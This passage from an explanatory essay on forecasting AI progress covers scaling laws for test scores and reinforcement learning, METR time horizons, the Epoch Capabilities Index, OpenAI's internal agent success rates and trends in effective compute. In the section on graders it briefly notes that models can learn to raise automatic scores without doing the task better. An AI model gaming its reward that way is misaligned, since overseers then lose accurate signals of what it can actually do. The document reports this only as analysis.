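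The 39% figure comes from a strict test. A task passed only if its scores followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so even a smooth S-curve counted as a failure. Lourie, Hu and Cho acknowledged that better techniques might solve some of these problems, and researchers have since found two such techniques.

One is to skip the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments at Apple and predicted test scores directly from training computation:

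−log *Q* = A/*C*^α

Here *Q* is the share of right answers, adjusted for guessing, and A and α are different for each test. They fitted the formula to the runs that used less computation, then predicted the scores of models that used up to 6.7 times as much. The average error over twelve tests was about two percentage points, although the error on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, was 5.6 points. They left out of the fit any score within five points of chance, so the fit doesn't cover the emergent cases.

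Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, went after exactly those cases. If a small model can't solve any of the problems, give it a hint. The hint can be part of a worked solution, or a stronger model can influence its choice of each token. Accuracy then rises smoothly with both the size of the hint and the size of the model. In its simplest form, their law is

accuracy = 1/(1 + e^−(β₁*C* + β₂*H* + β₃))

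In this formula *C* is the logarithm of the computation, so each extra unit means ten times as much, and *H* is the amount of help. One unit of help is worth β₂/β₁ of those tenfold increases. The researchers fit the constants to small models at many levels of help, then set *H* to zero and *C* to the size they care about. (The full version also has constants for the lowest and highest possible scores.)

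One method used Delphi models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to predict the GSM8K score of one trained with 10²³. The forecast was within three points of the actual score, 25.9%, while an ordinary curve fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low. On GSM8K and two much harder tests, the method reduced the median error across several model families from 21 points to 4.3. Forecasts are therefore possible even from models that score near zero on the original test, which researchers had long assumed was impossible. The method needs worked solutions, and the three-point result also required a stronger model that was given the solution.

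Average scores are also easier to predict than particular abilities. Krajewski and colleagues recall that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average performance on a set of programming problems from models that used a thousandth of the computation, but that larger models could do worse on individual problems. The link between loss and ability holds best when the data stay the same. The 2026 paper by Lourie and colleagues relies on an earlier finding that models with the same loss have the same abilities if their pretraining data match. But commercial developers constantly change their data, partly because better data produce better models.

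Scaling curves can also bend. Hoffmann and colleagues saw this in their own results, where fits to the smallest third and the largest third of their runs predicted different best model sizes. Genewein and colleagues call scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range and note that simple ones sometimes break down. A more flexible formula doesn't necessarily help. Krajewski's team tried one with a built-in bend, and its average error was 2.5 points, slightly higher than the simple law's 2.0. If a bend lies beyond the largest model anyone has trained, researchers have no data to locate it.

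### The ceiling in reinforcement learning

Developers expanded RL before they had much idea how to predict its results. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL (a GPU-hour is one hour on one AI processor), only 3.75% of the computation used for its pretraining. OpenAI increased its RL computation more than tenfold between o1 and o3. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report these figures in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, where they set out to find a scaling law for RL too.

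They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with eight billion weights that practised maths problems with checkable answers. They kept 1,000 problems out of training. Every 100 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of these, and the researchers recorded the share that passed. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

*R* = *R*₀ + (A − *R*₀)/(1 + (*C*_mid/*C*)^B)

*R* is the pass rate after computation *C*, and *R*₀ is the pass rate at the start. *A* is the ceiling, the pass rate that the curve approaches with unlimited training. *C*_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its total possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. If *B* is 1, the model makes two-thirds of the possible gain with twice the computation of *C*_mid, and 91% with ten times *C*_mid.

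For their longest run, the researchers fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours also matched the results up to 45,000. Before this, developers had little basis for choosing between training recipes except to run them at full size. Short runs could be misleading because some methods that started well leveled off at lower performance.

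The best recipe had a fitted ceiling of 0.61 on the smaller model, so even endless training would leave it failing about 39% of attempts. That limit applies to one starting model, one collection of problems and one recipe, not to RL in general. Doing the arithmetic in the model's last layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A different rule for updating the weights also raised it, while several other popular changes mainly helped the model approach its ceiling faster. A larger starting model helped most. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey that has since been updated, notes that the larger model overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the RL computation.

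Developers respond to a ceiling by changing the recipe. This favors continued progress, but it also means that no single one of these curves can show the eventual limit of RL. The range is also short, a factor of two from 50,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, whereas Marin forecast a pretraining run across a factor of 300.

Two papers from 2026 fill in some of the gaps. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* reports that the best model size and the main training settings follow power laws in the amount of RL computation, much as they do in pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* tries to predict the result of RL from the size of the pretrained model and the amount of text it has seen. Its runs were too short to determine the ceiling, because curves with very different ceilings can look alike while they are still rising. It therefore predicts only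 the slope in the middle of the curve.

### More attempts at the same problem

OpenAI's o1 curve showed accuracy rising with thinking time. Krajewski and colleagues give a formula for a simpler use of test-time compute, in which a model makes *k* attempts at a programming problem and succeeds if any of them passes the tests:

log(−log *Q*) = log A + α log *C* + β log *k* + δ log *C* log *k*

*Q* is now the share of problems solved within *k* attempts. The last term reflects that, in their data, extra attempts help more when the model has had more training. They fitted the formula to smaller models with up to 32 attempts. On the larger models and higher numbers of attempts that they had held back, its predictions were off by 2.8 percentage points on average.

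Extra attempts are most useful when something can pick out the good one. A programmer with a set of tests can keep the one success and throw away 31 failures, but a patient with 32 diagnoses can't. The starting chance matters too. If a model solves a problem on 5% of attempts, 32 independent attempts give it an 81% chance of solving it at least once:

1 − (1 − 0.05)³² ≈ 0.81

At a success rate of one in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 0.3%, and at a rate of zero, no amount of computation helps. The curve for a whole test averages over problems of all these kinds. It also describes separate attempts, so it may not apply to a model that spends the same computation on one long line of thought.

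### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

RL strengthens things that a model already does occasionally. In 2025 Yue and colleagues reported that models were more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt after RL, but that the original models solved more problems when both were given enough attempts. This suggested that RL had made the models more reliable and, if anything, narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

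A made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose the original model solves one problem on 10% of attempts and another on 1%. RL raises the first rate to 90%, but the model stops using the only strategy that works on the second problem, so that rate falls to zero. The average first-attempt success rate rises from 5.5% to 45%. But with 1,024 attempts, the original model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only the first.

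*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Liu and colleagues found the opposite, with longer training increasing the range of problems a model could solve. Cheng's team then used RL to train two models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, on 48,000 maths problems and gave them up to 1,024 attempts at each test problem. Their results mostly matched Yue's, especially in maths. But on BoxNet, a puzzle that the original Qwen model rarely solved, RL raised its success rate on a single attempt from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share it solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training reversed the direction of RL's effect on one programming test.

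Cheng and colleagues also compared 16 of the Qwen model's solutions per question from before and after RL, grouping them by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the later solutions used a strategy that appeared in none of the model's 16 earlier ones. In one programming question, for example, the original model always compared all the pairs, and after RL it usually used a faster search.

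That doesn't prove that RL created a new strategy, because a strategy the original model used 5% of the time would be missing from 16 samples about 44% of the time. The team's mathematical explanation doesn't require new strategies either. It treats the model as choosing a strategy from a fixed library and then carrying it out. RL makes the strategies that worked on the training problems more likely, both on those problems and on others the model treats as similar. The model improves on a new problem if those strategies work there and gets worse if they don't. This can widen or narrow the range of problems it solves in a given number of attempts. Because the theory assumes the library is fixed, it can't settle whether RL ever adds new strategies.

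Both effects are therefore real, and which one appears depends on the model, the training problems and the test. The length of training may also matter. Cheng's team trained for 200 steps, while Khatri's longest run lasted 7,400.

RL can contribute to continued progress even if it only makes models more reliable at things they can already do. A model that gets each step right half the time will finish a 20-step job, in which every step has to go right, about once in a million attempts. If RL raises its success rate on each step to 99%, it will finish 82% of the time. The model could already do every step, but in practice its ability to finish the job is new. The improved model can also attempt harder problems in the next round of training, so the range of things it can occasionally do changes over time.

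AI systems have also produced results that were not in their training data. Genewein and colleagues mention a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. Such a proof might combine familiar steps in an order nobody had tried, or it might need a step the model hadn't learned in pretraining. The difference hardly matters to a mathematician, but it would matter if some goal, perhaps AGI, depended on a strategy that a pretrained model would essentially never try, because RL would then have no success to reward.

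Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen and Gemma the same maths training, and on many tasks outside maths one improved while the other got worse. Khatri's curve predicts results only on problems from the same collection as the training problems, so a developer can use it to decide how long to train on maths, but not to predict how that training will affect a model's legal advice.

### Forecasting a system unlike any yet built

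Even a forecast for a larger version of a familiar model is less certain than a single curve makes it appear. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted scaling curves to four published sets of pretraining runs in the standard way, then looked for other values of the curves' constants that matched the runs at least as well. When extended to 300 times the largest amount of computation in the data, the curves for each set differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set, in the computation needed to reach the same loss.

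The factors are so large partly because loss curves are flat. In the worked example, lowering the loss by 2% from 1.86 takes about five times the computation. Marin's error of 0.2% was therefore excellent, since it corresponds to perhaps 15% more or less computation. Marin's result shows that a careful team can get such a forecast right, though a team with different runs may have several good fits and no way to choose between them. Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend calculating the whole range and provide a method for doing so.

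A scaling curve describes only the design it was fitted to. Khatri's ceilings moved when the team changed the recipe, and a replacement for the transformer would have its own constants. Researchers can train small versions of a new design and fit a new curve. Lourie and colleagues did this in a 2026 study of a long-running debate about where in a transformer to put the operations that keep its numbers in a sensible range, and they found that one arrangement works better as models grow. Scaling laws can therefore help engineers compare inventions they already have, but can't be used to predict when the next one will come. A forecast that leaves out new inventions may be too low as easily as too high.

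Forecasting an ability that no system has yet shown is even harder. The hinting method can predict a score that starts near zero, but only if researchers have the answers and can show the small models part of a solution. They can't do this for a disease that nobody can cure or a theory that nobody has thought of, because there is no known solution to take hints from. Researchers can test models on easier tasks instead, but then they have to assume that success on those tasks carries over to the real one.

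The pretraining formula predicts a model's loss, and nothing in it corresponds to AGI. A model whose loss had fallen to E, the lowest value the formula allows, would predict human writing as well as anything can. The formula doesn't show whether that model could run a research laboratory for ten years or only write convincingly about how people do it.

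## What measured progress shows, and whether it extends to work that is hard to check

A more direct way to measure progress is to give finished systems whole tasks and see how long a task they can complete. METR, a non-profit, does this, and its chart of the results is the best-known evidence that current methods are still producing gains. By November 2026, leading models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. However, most of METR's tasks have results that a computer program can check, which no program can do for a choice of research question or a philosophical argument.

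### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR rates each model by its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. The staff collect self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a program that scores the result. They pay professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks as quickly as possible, and the geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length. An AI agent then makes six attempts at every task, and the staff fit a curve to its results:

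log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success at a task that takes a person *t* minutes. A better agent has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At *p* = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. With α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, for example, the horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. The same agent would succeed about 65% of the time at tasks half that long and about 35% of the time at tasks twice that long.

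A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take human professionals, and agents usually finish several times faster. It doesn't mean that the agent can do anything a person can do in two hours. The professionals knew little about each task beforehand, so METR compares them to a new employee or a freelancer, not to someone who already knows the project. The parts of a long task must also depend on one another. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems are still one-hour tasks, while debugging a complex system can be a long task because each repair exposes another fault.

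The human times are themselves estimates. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Typically, about four people attempted each task, but for 29% of the tasks METR had no usable measurement and relied on an expert's estimate.

### The November 2026 update

Early in 2026, the best models began to become too capable for the tasks to measure well. None of the tasks was longer than 30 hours, and METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In January, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, had predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that this forecast already looked too low by early March. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12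 hours, more than double the figure for a model released two and a half months earlier. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds tasks that take people far longer and others that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the length of task models can handle is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Cotra had thought models were unlikely to complete week-long tasks, which are about 40 hours of work, before 2027.

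A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold a year. METR's first estimate, in 2025, was a doubling every seven months, which is growth by a factor of 3.3 a year. Over three years, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 35 at the older rate and about 1,000 at the newer one.

The faster pace might not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after an earlier update in January, predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizeable share of developers' computing spending. While RL is a small part of the budget, a developer can spend ten times as much on it without raising the total much. Once RL is half of the budget, the same increase makes the total more than five times as large. The November figures show no slowdown yet.

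### How far to trust the trend

The doubling time is more trustworthy than any single horizon. After the update, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people would make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. Counting the people who tried a task and failed, whom METR's averages leave out, lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%.

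This pattern makes sense because an error that shortens every human time by the same factor also shortens every model's horizon by that factor, so the growth rate stays the same. An error that varies with task length would change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out one such error, because METR may have recruited stronger professionals for the harder tasks. If so, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and the true horizon has been growing faster than the chart shows.

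METR's own checks also show that the levels it estimates are uncertain. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models using more tasks and new testing software, and most of the results stayed within the earlier confidence intervals. In a later note, METR (2026) estimated that the choice of tasks often makes the results uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

Nguyen and Fithian ask whether tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Over most of the range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, but between 2 and 30 minutes it hardly rises at all. A model whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. This makes some of the early growth less impressive, but not the growth since the spring of 2025, because the best models had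 passed 30 minutes by then. There could be another range where difficulty hardly rises among the much longer tasks that METR is now adding, and a model that reached it would appear to improve suddenly.

The same difficulty affects any claim that AI is improving exponentially. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that such claims need a scale with equal units of improvement, just as degrees Celsius are equal units of temperature, and that AI has no such scale. That is right, but it mainly affects claims about the shape of the curve. A developer can still learn from the chart that models fail at fewer week-long programming tasks than they did a year ago.

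### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI takes a different approach and combines the results of many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A simple average wouldn't work, because few models have taken all the same tests, and a test stops being informative when every new model gets nearly full marks. The index instead uses item-response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. In its usual form, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

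1/(1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores together. On the index's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. For an invented question with *b* = 140 and *a* = 0.2, the formula gives the first model a 12% chance and the second an 88% chance. Models that have taken both an old test and a new one allow the program to place the two tests on the same scale. As Nguyen and Fithian note, the price of combining so many benchmarks is that a point on the index has no everyday meaning, unlike an hour of work.

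Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined four measures: the index, METR's time horizons, a set of mathematics benchmarks and WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data for each measure and checked which best predicted the later data. Progress had clearly sped up on the first three measures. Two straight lines fit best, one for models that reason at length before answering and one for models that don't. The reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Developers also began using more RL and more test-time compute in the same few months that reasoning models appeared, so we can't tell from these data how much each of the three changes contributed.

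WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this is because the test gives a model only five chances to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent RL training has not focused on. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the researchers might have missed an acceleration.

The three measures that sped up are not fully independent evidence, because all of them rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and developers have concentrated their RL. Progress on WeirdML did not speed up, even though it also consists of programming problems with checkable results. If RL had made models better at programming in general, some of the improvement should have appeared there.

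### What a 50% success rate is worth

An agent that fails half the time may be useful to someone who can check its work, but hardly anyone would leave it in charge of a payroll. The simplest way to estimate a horizon at higher reliability is to assume that failure is equally likely at every moment of a task. If the 50% horizon is *h*, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

*p* = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

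Solving for *t* gives *h* × log *p*/log 0.5. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours:

| Success rate required | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours |
| 99% | 9 minutes |

The 50% horizon should therefore be about 3.1 times the 80% horizon. But GPT-5's horizons were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 5.5, according to METR figures collected in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The ratio for OpenAI's earlier o3 was 4.6. Both models did worse on short tasks than the assumption implies, or better on long ones.

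Part of the mismatch may come from METR's fitted curve. According to the March note, a few failures on very easy tasks can make the curve too flat, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon. For recent models, other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Lowering GPT-5's 50% horizon by 15% and raising its 80% horizon by 50% would reduce the ratio between them to 3.1, so the assumption might be roughly right on average.

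In METR's tests, GPT-5 mostly either could do a task or couldn't. Among tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded on all six attempts at about a third and failed on all six at another third. If failures were random slips, each of these results should have occurred on fewer than 7% of those tasks. Rerunning GPT-5 on a task it can't do wastes money, but a user who learns to recognise those tasks can get far better than 50% reliability on the rest.

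METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a handful of faulty ones would ruin the result. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of a mistake in the instructions, no model could succeed on 99% of them.

### What happens when researchers delegate their own work

OpenAI has begun to publish figures from its own staff's work. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. A second report under the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) of November, examines how unevenly coding agents perform on such work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds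 Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often the agents finished without human help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI had used computation freely. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of coding agents in a day.

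The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that these figures discredit the famous charts. Comparing horizons at 80% success, he converts models' scores on the Epoch index into the horizons that METR would be expected to find. For the best models on 1 September he gets 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own staff's tasks (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the figure he takes from Google (about 9 minutes). When he compares the same models on both sides, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. He says the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the charts would predict. In his view, benchmark designers choose clear-cut tasks because a machine can score them, and real work is messier.

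A rough calculation supports part of this. Treat each of OpenAI's bands as a single task length, 2.8 hours for the first and 5.7 for the second (the geometric midpoints), and draw METR's curve through the two points:

| Horizon on OpenAI's own tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| At 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% figures are extrapolated well below the shortest band, but October's is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratio implies. He is right that progress was slow at that level of reliability. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is not far behind the benchmark's rate. Agents finished many more of the long jobs but still failed about one in five of the short ones.

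The data also suggest that failure is not equally likely at every moment of a task. If it were, doubling a task's length would square the chance of success, so 46% would fall to 21%. In October the success rate fell only to 35%. In OpenAI's work, the length of a task seems to matter less than the kind of task.

Naam's largest ratio depends on his conversion from the Epoch index. If METR's working week (40 hours) is a 50% horizon, as its headline figures usually are, the ratios in the previous section imply an 80% horizon of about 7 to 13 hours rather than 26.7, which is still 35 to 65 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. At 50% success, METR's 40 hours is about 18 times the horizon on OpenAI's own tasks.

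The two horizons measure different things, however. METR counts a success when the result passes an automated check. OpenAI counts tasks the agent finished without human intervention, so a researcher who steps in to clarify a vague request may turn a success into a failure. METR's human times come from contractors who are new to the project. If OpenAI's estimates assume researchers who know their own code, a two-hour OpenAI task contains more work than a two-hour METR task. Researchers also choose what to delegate, and they probably give agents harder jobs as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

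Impossible tasks, which Naam lists among critics' objections, could affect the 80% horizon most. Suppose that no agent can do 15% of the jobs alone, because it lacks a permission or because the idea behind the experiment was wrong. Even a perfect agent would then succeed only 85% of the time. Because 80% is so close to that limit, the 80% horizon would be short and would rise slowly, even if the agent were improving quickly.

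Much of the difference comes from things that make real work hard, such as missing context, unclear aims and other people, so the ratio of 133 doesn't measure how much METR exaggerates. METR's agents also did worse on messier tasks, and their results fell substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic score. METR's chart is good evidence of how fast models are improving at well-specified technical work, but a manager who used it to decide how long a job to hand over would expect far too much.

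### Tasks that need judgement

The November update also tested models on work that no program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This second task may be the same one that METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 in September, which used a collection of rated conceptual arguments.

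Models are improving at designing evaluations. METR rates newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". That isn't enough to establish a trend, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish. Such work has no natural unit of measurement like the hour, and every data point takes an expert's time.

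Earlier tests give some idea of what goes wrong. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. These are mistakes about what to aim for, which a task with an automatic score specifies in advance. The results were similar for the model's successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, which METR (2026) judged a substantial step up on verifiable tasks but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

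How much these failures matter depends on the target. The median person couldn't design a useful evaluation of an AI system either, so a system that fails at this could still be AGI as Genewein and colleagues define it. The failure matters much more for a system that has to match teams of experts or decide by itself what to investigate next.

The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised to see models fall short on open-ended tasks. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), which he wrote with Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, describes a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The three of them think that AI will be transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but that people and organisations will adapt more slowly, and that this will mostly determine how soon the effects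 arrive. METR's results fit the idea of a gap but don't show that it is growing, which would require measuring both kinds of work on the same scale.

### Why a fast verifier matters for training

The training methods would lead one to expect this kind of gap. RL needs a great many attempts and a score for each one. Sixteen attempts at each of the 7,500 problems that the *K2-Horizon* team kept come to 120,000 attempts in a single pass. Software tests can score each attempt in seconds or minutes. If an expert needed an hour for each, scoring a single pass would take about 60 years of full-time work.

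Some results also take too long to arrive. A programmer knows within minutes whether the tests pass, but a scientist may wait years to learn whether a new line of research was a good choice, and by then the developers will have replaced the model several times.

Graders also make mistakes. Suppose one attempt in sixteen is good and the grader is wrong 20% of the time. For every sixteen attempts, it will approve on average 0.8 good ones and 3 bad ones, so nearly 80% of what it approves is bad. If four attempts in sixteen were good, 43% of the approved attempts would be bad. An unreliable grader therefore does the most damage where success is rare, which is also where training could help most.

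Developers usually respond by collecting human judgements and training a second model to predict them. This grader can then score as many attempts as they like. OpenAI's InstructGPT learned from human preferences in this way. Learned graders remove most of the cost of human grading, and even a poor one can help. In the example above, only one attempt in sixteen was good, but about one in five of the attempts the grader approved was good. If the grader's errors are random, training still pushes the model in the right direction.

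A learned grader's errors are often systematic. If it gives higher scores to confident writing, it will do so every time, and more training will then produce more confident writing whether or not the arguments improve. Models can also learn to raise automatic scores of any kind without doing the task better. METR's philosophical task is a useful check because it tests scoring arguments, which a learned grader has to do, and models were worse at it than people. If graders reached human level on tests like this, that would be a good sign for RL on hard-to-check work.

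Even with human-level graders, more ambitious targets would be hard to evaluate. If a system's work is better than anything its judges could produce, they may not be able to tell a brilliant plan from a plausible bad one. Judging is often easier than doing, and people can check proofs they couldn't have found, so they can supervise work somewhat beyond their own ability. But the test for ASI that Genewein and colleagues imagine compares a system with ten years of work by a huge team of experts, and nobody could run it often enough to train on it. Some tasks have a clear real-world result, such as whether a drug works. Developers can wait for these results instead of relying on judges, but they get few of them.

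The other main reply is that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to tasks that are hard to check. Writing a long proof and planning a research project both involve dividing up a problem, noticing mistakes and abandoning approaches that aren't working. There is some evidence that skills do carry over. In seven months, OpenAI's agents doubled their unaided success on the company's own two-to-four-hour tasks, which are messier than benchmark tasks. Models also got better at designing evaluations. METR has found that time horizons are growing exponentially in other domains too, although they start from very different lengths.

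Other evidence suggests that skills don't carry over so easily. Cheng and colleagues found that RL in mathematics had mixed effects on other tasks, and progress on WeirdML didn't speed up even though the benchmark tests programming. Improvements that look like transfer may have other causes, since developers also changed the pretraining data and the software around the agents. OpenAI's tasks are mostly technical work close to what the models practise, so results on them can't show how far the benefit extends.

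Developers could test for transfer more directly by giving one copy of a pretrained model RL on checkable tasks only, giving another copy no RL, and having experts grade both on judgement tasks without knowing which was which. If the first copy did clearly better, and its lead grew with more RL, developers would have a reason to expect progress on judgement from existing training methods. If not, they would need better graders or a way for models to learn from a small number of slow, uncertain results.

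## Whether data, chips, power and money will last

AI systems have kept improving partly because developers have used several times more computation every year. That growth can't continue forever, so the case for a clear path depends on how many more years data, chips, power and money can sustain it, and on how much systems would still improve after it ended.

### Effective compute

Researchers combine hardware, spending and algorithms into a single quantity called effective compute, which treats a better algorithm as extra hardware. If a new method needs half the computation for the same result, effective compute doubles. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from the trends of the past decade. Each year, a dollar has bought about 1.5 times as much computation, companies have spent about 2.5 times as much on hardware, and algorithms have become about three times as efficient:

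1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to tenfold a year, which would mean ten-billion-fold growth over another decade. They also warn that the errors in the three numbers compound, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

If spending stays level instead of growing 2.5-fold a year, effective compute still grows 4.5-fold a year. Genewein and colleagues use a factor of four to be cautious. At that rate, today's AI would become very cheap even if nobody built anything better. A job that needs $1 billion of computation today would cost about $244,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten.

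Most of that remaining growth comes from algorithms, and theirs is the least certain of the three numbers.

### Where the gains in efficiency came from

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by comparing how much training computation models from different years needed to reach the same performance. If the amount falls tenfold in two years, efficiency has grown about 3.2-fold a year. Epoch AI gives the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 but scored far higher on MMLU. This implies that efficiency grew two- to fivefold a year.

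Researchers have few models to compare when they estimate how quickly AI algorithms are becoming more efficient, because they often don't know how much computation a model used and older tests stop being useful. For pretraining, the error bars on published estimates range from 1.1 to 300 times a year. For pretraining and post-training together, Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of about ten times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

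In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern transformer, replaced its improvements with older versions and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most of the improvements each reduced computation by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes reduced it by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the kind of network most language models used before the transformer. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7.

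They found more when they trained both designs at several sizes. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extended to a typical large training run of 2023, it reaches 352-fold. Growing model size and data at the same rate, as Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended, adds a factor of 3.7, and everything else adds 2.6:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

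Two changes that matter more at larger scale therefore account for 88% of the gain (measured in logarithms, because the factors multiply). But Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the progress to many small improvements.

The figure of 352 comes from extrapolating the LSTM's curve by a factor of about 100,000, and the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million weights. A small error in the curve's slope would greatly change the result, and better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap.

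Even so, the result shows a problem with multiplying the three trends. Companies already train transformers, so they can't gain from switching again. When they use more computation, their models improve along the transformer's scaling curve. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM would appear to grow by 63% a year even if nobody invented anything. Part of the threefold annual improvement may therefore be a side effect of growing computation, and that part would disappear if computation stopped growing.

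An experiment that the Dwarkesh Podcast published in September 2026 gives a better idea of what would be left. The team trained small models with published recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, and compared them on ten fairly easy tests. The newest data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12, and the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Using both cut it by a factor of about 15, or a factor of 1.57 per year.

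| Assumption | Growth in effective compute per year | Over five years |
|---|---|---|
| All three trends continue | 11.25 times | 180,000 times |
| Spending is level, algorithms improve 3-fold | 4.5 times | 1,800 times |
| Spending is level, algorithms and data improve 1.57-fold | 2.4 times | 72 times |
| Spending is level, only hardware improves | 1.5 times | 8 times |

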